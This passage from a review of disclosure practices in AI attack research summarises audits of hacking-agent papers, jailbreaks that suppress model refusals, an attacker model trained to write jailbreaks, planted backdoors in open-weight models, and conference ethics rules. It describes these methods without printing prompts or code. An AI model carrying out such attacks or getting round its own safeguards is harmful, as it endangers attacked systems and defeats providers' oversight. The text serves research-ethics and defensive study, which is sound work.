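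A later audit covered research that produces something closer to a ready-to-use attack tool. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2025) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, each presenting an AI agent that could break into computer systems with little or no human help. They found 35 through a database of published research and 19 more, all preprints, by following citations of two early papers. Happe scored each paper on eleven points, such as whether it mentioned misuse and under what conditions its code was released. As a check, two AI models scored the papers separately, and Happe and Cito reviewed every disagreement.

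The papers split evenly on release. Twenty-seven made the agent's source code or its attack prompts public, and 27 did neither.

| | Released code or prompts | Released neither |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 27 | 27 |
| Recognised that others could misuse the work | 19 | 12 |
| Took a concrete countermeasure | 4 | 4 |
| Took a concrete countermeasure or gave general security advice | 11 | 7 |

Although 31 of the 54 papers acknowledged the potential for misuse, the researchers took concrete countermeasures in only eight. Reporting a flaw to the company concerned, restricting access for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers counted as a concrete countermeasure.

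Only four of the 27 papers in the right-hand column said that they were withholding or restricting material for security reasons. The other 23 didn't mention whether the agent was available. Their authors may have been cautious, but they may equally have had a commercial interest in the code or never got round to tidying it up. The papers that released nothing also mentioned misuse less often than those that released something, which suggests that fear of misuse was not the usual motive. The four countermeasures in the right-hand column are the four stated decisions to withhold or restrict material. The four in the other column are all specific advice to defenders.

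About half of the papers that recognised misuse offered defenders at least some guidance, compared with 9 percent of the rest. Concrete countermeasures appeared in 7 of the 31 papers that recognised misuse and 1 of the other 23, a gap that could be due to chance in so small a sample (p = 0.12).

Ninety-one percent of the researchers described some protection for their experiments, such as running the agent on an isolated network or having a person approve its commands. These precautions prevent accidents during the research, but anyone who downloads the agent can remove them.

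The finding closest to activation editing is that nine papers described deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards so that it would carry out the attack, and none mentioned telling the model's provider. Three other papers relied on models with weaker safeguards. In the one paper that covered new flaws in ordinary products, the researchers did report them to the makers. This is only one case, but Happe and Cito think researchers now treat bypassing a refusal as too routine to report. They include themselves in this criticism. They traced citations from two early papers, one of them their own from 2023, and say that both used prompts to suppress refusals.

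Like Lent and colleagues, Happe and Cito could observe only what researchers reported. They also looked only at work on hacking agents, and people who build those may behave differently from people who study how models refuse. Peer review seems to have had little effect on whether papers discussed ethics. Preprints did so more often than published papers, but the samples were too small to establish that the difference was real.

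### A shared channel for reporting flaws

A researcher who finds a new way past a model's refusals may not know whom to tell, whether the company wants to hear about it, or whether the tests broke the company's terms of service. Legal protection is also limited. Lent and colleagues note that in the United States, protection for good-faith security research comes from a guideline for federal prosecutors, which the Justice Department updated in 2022, and not from a statute.

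*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that researchers report flaws in general-purpose AI on a standard form and follow agreed rules while testing. They asked companies to run reporting programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs and to promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers. They also called for shared infrastructure to send each report to every developer it might concern, since a flaw in one model often appears in others.

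Computer security already has organisations that receive and pass on such warnings, called Computer Emergency Response Teams. Lent and colleagues describe how researchers can go to one when they cannot find the right company or fear that publication would help criminals. An equivalent for AI would relieve researchers of much of the correspondence that makes disclosure hard to scale. When somebody breaks a defence, the organisation could also warn every developer who was planning to use it.

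Progress towards a common practice appears slow, at least among researchers who build hacking agents. In their 2026 revision, Happe and Cito still called for an agreed way to disclose bypassed refusals that would give providers enough time to respond before the technique became widely known. Many of the papers they audited predate Longpre's proposal, so the absence of such reports is weak evidence that researchers have rejected it.

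### Three partial releases

Researchers who publish an attack can withhold part of it. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) reviewed fifty papers on one family of attacks, defences and related methods. They found that some teams release code openly, some delay it, and some add a statement about disclosure. Three recent ethics statements show how much these arrangements can differ. In each case, the value of withholding depends on how easily a reader could recreate the missing item from what the researchers published.

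Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Representation Hijacking*, described a new jailbreak that worked on hosted and open-weight models. They told safety teams at several leading AI companies well in advance, and sent copies of the paper to everyone they thought it could affect. They say they worked with the companies so that protections were "considered or in place" before publication, which would include protections that were considered but not built.

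The team promised to publish its analysis tools and the scripts that generate the attack, but not all of the harmful examples. Withholding examples is worthwhile because it avoids printing dangerous answers, but it does little to stop anyone from using the attack, since the scripts can produce new prompts. The team also says that other researchers can check the work through controlled access "as described in our ethics statement", but that statement gives no procedure for obtaining access.

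*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested three commercial models in 15 conversations, four of which ended in a jailbreak. Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, withheld the prompts that worked and the descriptions of two of the five harmful goals. Other researchers can ask for the full material, and "verified" safety researchers can get summaries of the two withheld goals, though the paper does not explain how researchers are verified.

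The released items include an attacker model that Owiredu-Ashley trained to write jailbreaks because ordinary models often refused to. Withholding the prompts is therefore less of an obstacle, since someone who has the attacker model can keep trying to generate new ones, even though it was unreliable.

Owiredu-Ashley did not notify Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, reasoning that the general approach was already well known and the work had revealed no new technical flaw. But Owiredu-Ashley also withheld the prompts because their exact wording could help an attacker. If so, the wording is probably worth sending to the companies, which could test their next models against it.

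Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, come closest to activation editing. They planted backdoors in several open-weight models and used steering to study what the backdoors had in common. They published the code for finding and testing the relevant internal features, but did not publish the altered models or the data used to plant the backdoors. They acknowledged that the findings could help someone design a backdoor that avoids detection, and judged the work mainly defensive.

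| Study | Who heard in advance | What the researchers released or promised | What they kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues | Safety teams at several AI companies | Analysis tools and attack scripts | Some harmful examples |
| Owiredu-Ashley | No company | Testing software, records and an attacker model | Successful prompts and two test goals |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | No notice reported | Code for finding and testing features | Altered models and backdoor training data |

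The researchers say a reader could recreate the backdoored models they withheld by using attack methods that were already public and details in the paper's appendix. Withholding the models therefore only delays a capable attacker, but it also prevents anyone from downloading one by mistake and building a product on it.

That benefit mostly disappears when the altered model has no refusals, because people who download it generally know what it is and want it. Anyone with a working removal script could quickly make another, so a team that published the script but kept its altered models private would be withholding very little.

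Lent and colleagues ask whether it is still right to publish a paper when its code is too dangerous to share. The question is fair for a simple attack, since a good description may be nearly as useful as the code. But publishing only the paper can warn developers and policymakers without giving every reader a finished tool. Withholding the code matters most when building the tool takes scarce skill or a lot of tedious work.

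### What conferences require

Conferences can influence these choices because researchers depend on them to get published. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences, all of which reserve the right to reject a paper that doesn't comply. USENIX Security, a leading conference, has the most demanding rules. Every paper needs a separate ethics section that identifies the people the research could affect, weighs benefits against harms and explains the decision to go ahead. Authors must also describe how they reduced the harms or list the ones they left unaddressed. If they found a vulnerability, the conference expects coordinated disclosure.

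Other conferences have looser rules. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also requires an ethics section, but requires most of its contents only in certain cases. Two of the six conferences give authors only a sentence or two of guidance.

Most of the 54 papers on hacking agents would have fallen short of USENIX's standard. Only 37 percent had a separate ethics section, and 7 percent explicitly weighed the harms and explained the decision to publish. The comparison is a little unfair because most of the papers came out before the rules did, but it gives a baseline for papers from 2027 onwards.

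Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by writing about harm without preventing any. A team that tests an agent on an isolated network and uses only known techniques has no human subjects to protect and no new vulnerability to disclose. It could describe the dangers, publish the agent and still comply. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask authors directly under what conditions they are releasing their code and what defenders can do about it. They also want ethics statements to consider how better models would change the risk. Only two of the 54 papers acknowledged that their agents would become more dangerous as models improved.

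Something similar has happened at machine-learning and language-technology conferences. Papers at the ACL's conferences fall under a general code of ethics for computing, yet half of those in Lent and colleagues' sample did not discuss ethics. The ACL's checklist for authors includes a question on whether they have discussed potential risks. NeurIPS, where the refusal paper appeared, used to ask for a statement on each paper's broader impact. Happe and Cito cite an audit of those statements and conclude from it that a norm alone does not make researchers deal with harm.

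### When checking a result means sharing the attack

The same conferences want results that others can check, and for attack research the easiest way to allow this is to publish the attack. In 2025 USENIX Security began to expect authors to share their code and data by default and to justify anything they withheld. In its checklist that year, NeurIPS encouraged authors to release code but let them decline if they gave a reason. It also asked them to describe their safeguards for releases with a high risk of misuse. Neither policy forces authors to publish a dangerous tool, but under a rule like USENIX's, only those who withhold something have to justify their choice.

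Reviewers can add to this pressure unintentionally. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe attacks only in general terms, include no attack code, and advise researchers to consider contacting providers before releasing an attack that works on commercial systems. But one of the eight questions in their quality checklist is whether a study released code or other materials for reproducing it. A team that withheld its code to prevent misuse would score lower on that question than a team that released its code without considering misuse.

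Openness has also brought benefits. The three studies with partial releases all used AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests from the 2023 adversarial-suffix project. Because the set is public, researchers in different countries can test attacks and defences on the same requests and compare the results. It has also helped attackers, since Owiredu-Ashley included part of it in the attacker model's training data. However, a list of harmful requests without answers is fairly safe to publish, and its usefulness is weak evidence on whether attack code should be public too.

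A conference could have its reviewers run restricted attack code privately, confirm that it produces the reported figures and say so in the published paper. Readers would then have better evidence than the authors' word, and other researchers could apply for the code. Reviewing would take longer, and reviewers would have to keep the files secure. Somebody else would have to vet later applicants, because a conference's reviewers disperse once the programme is settled.
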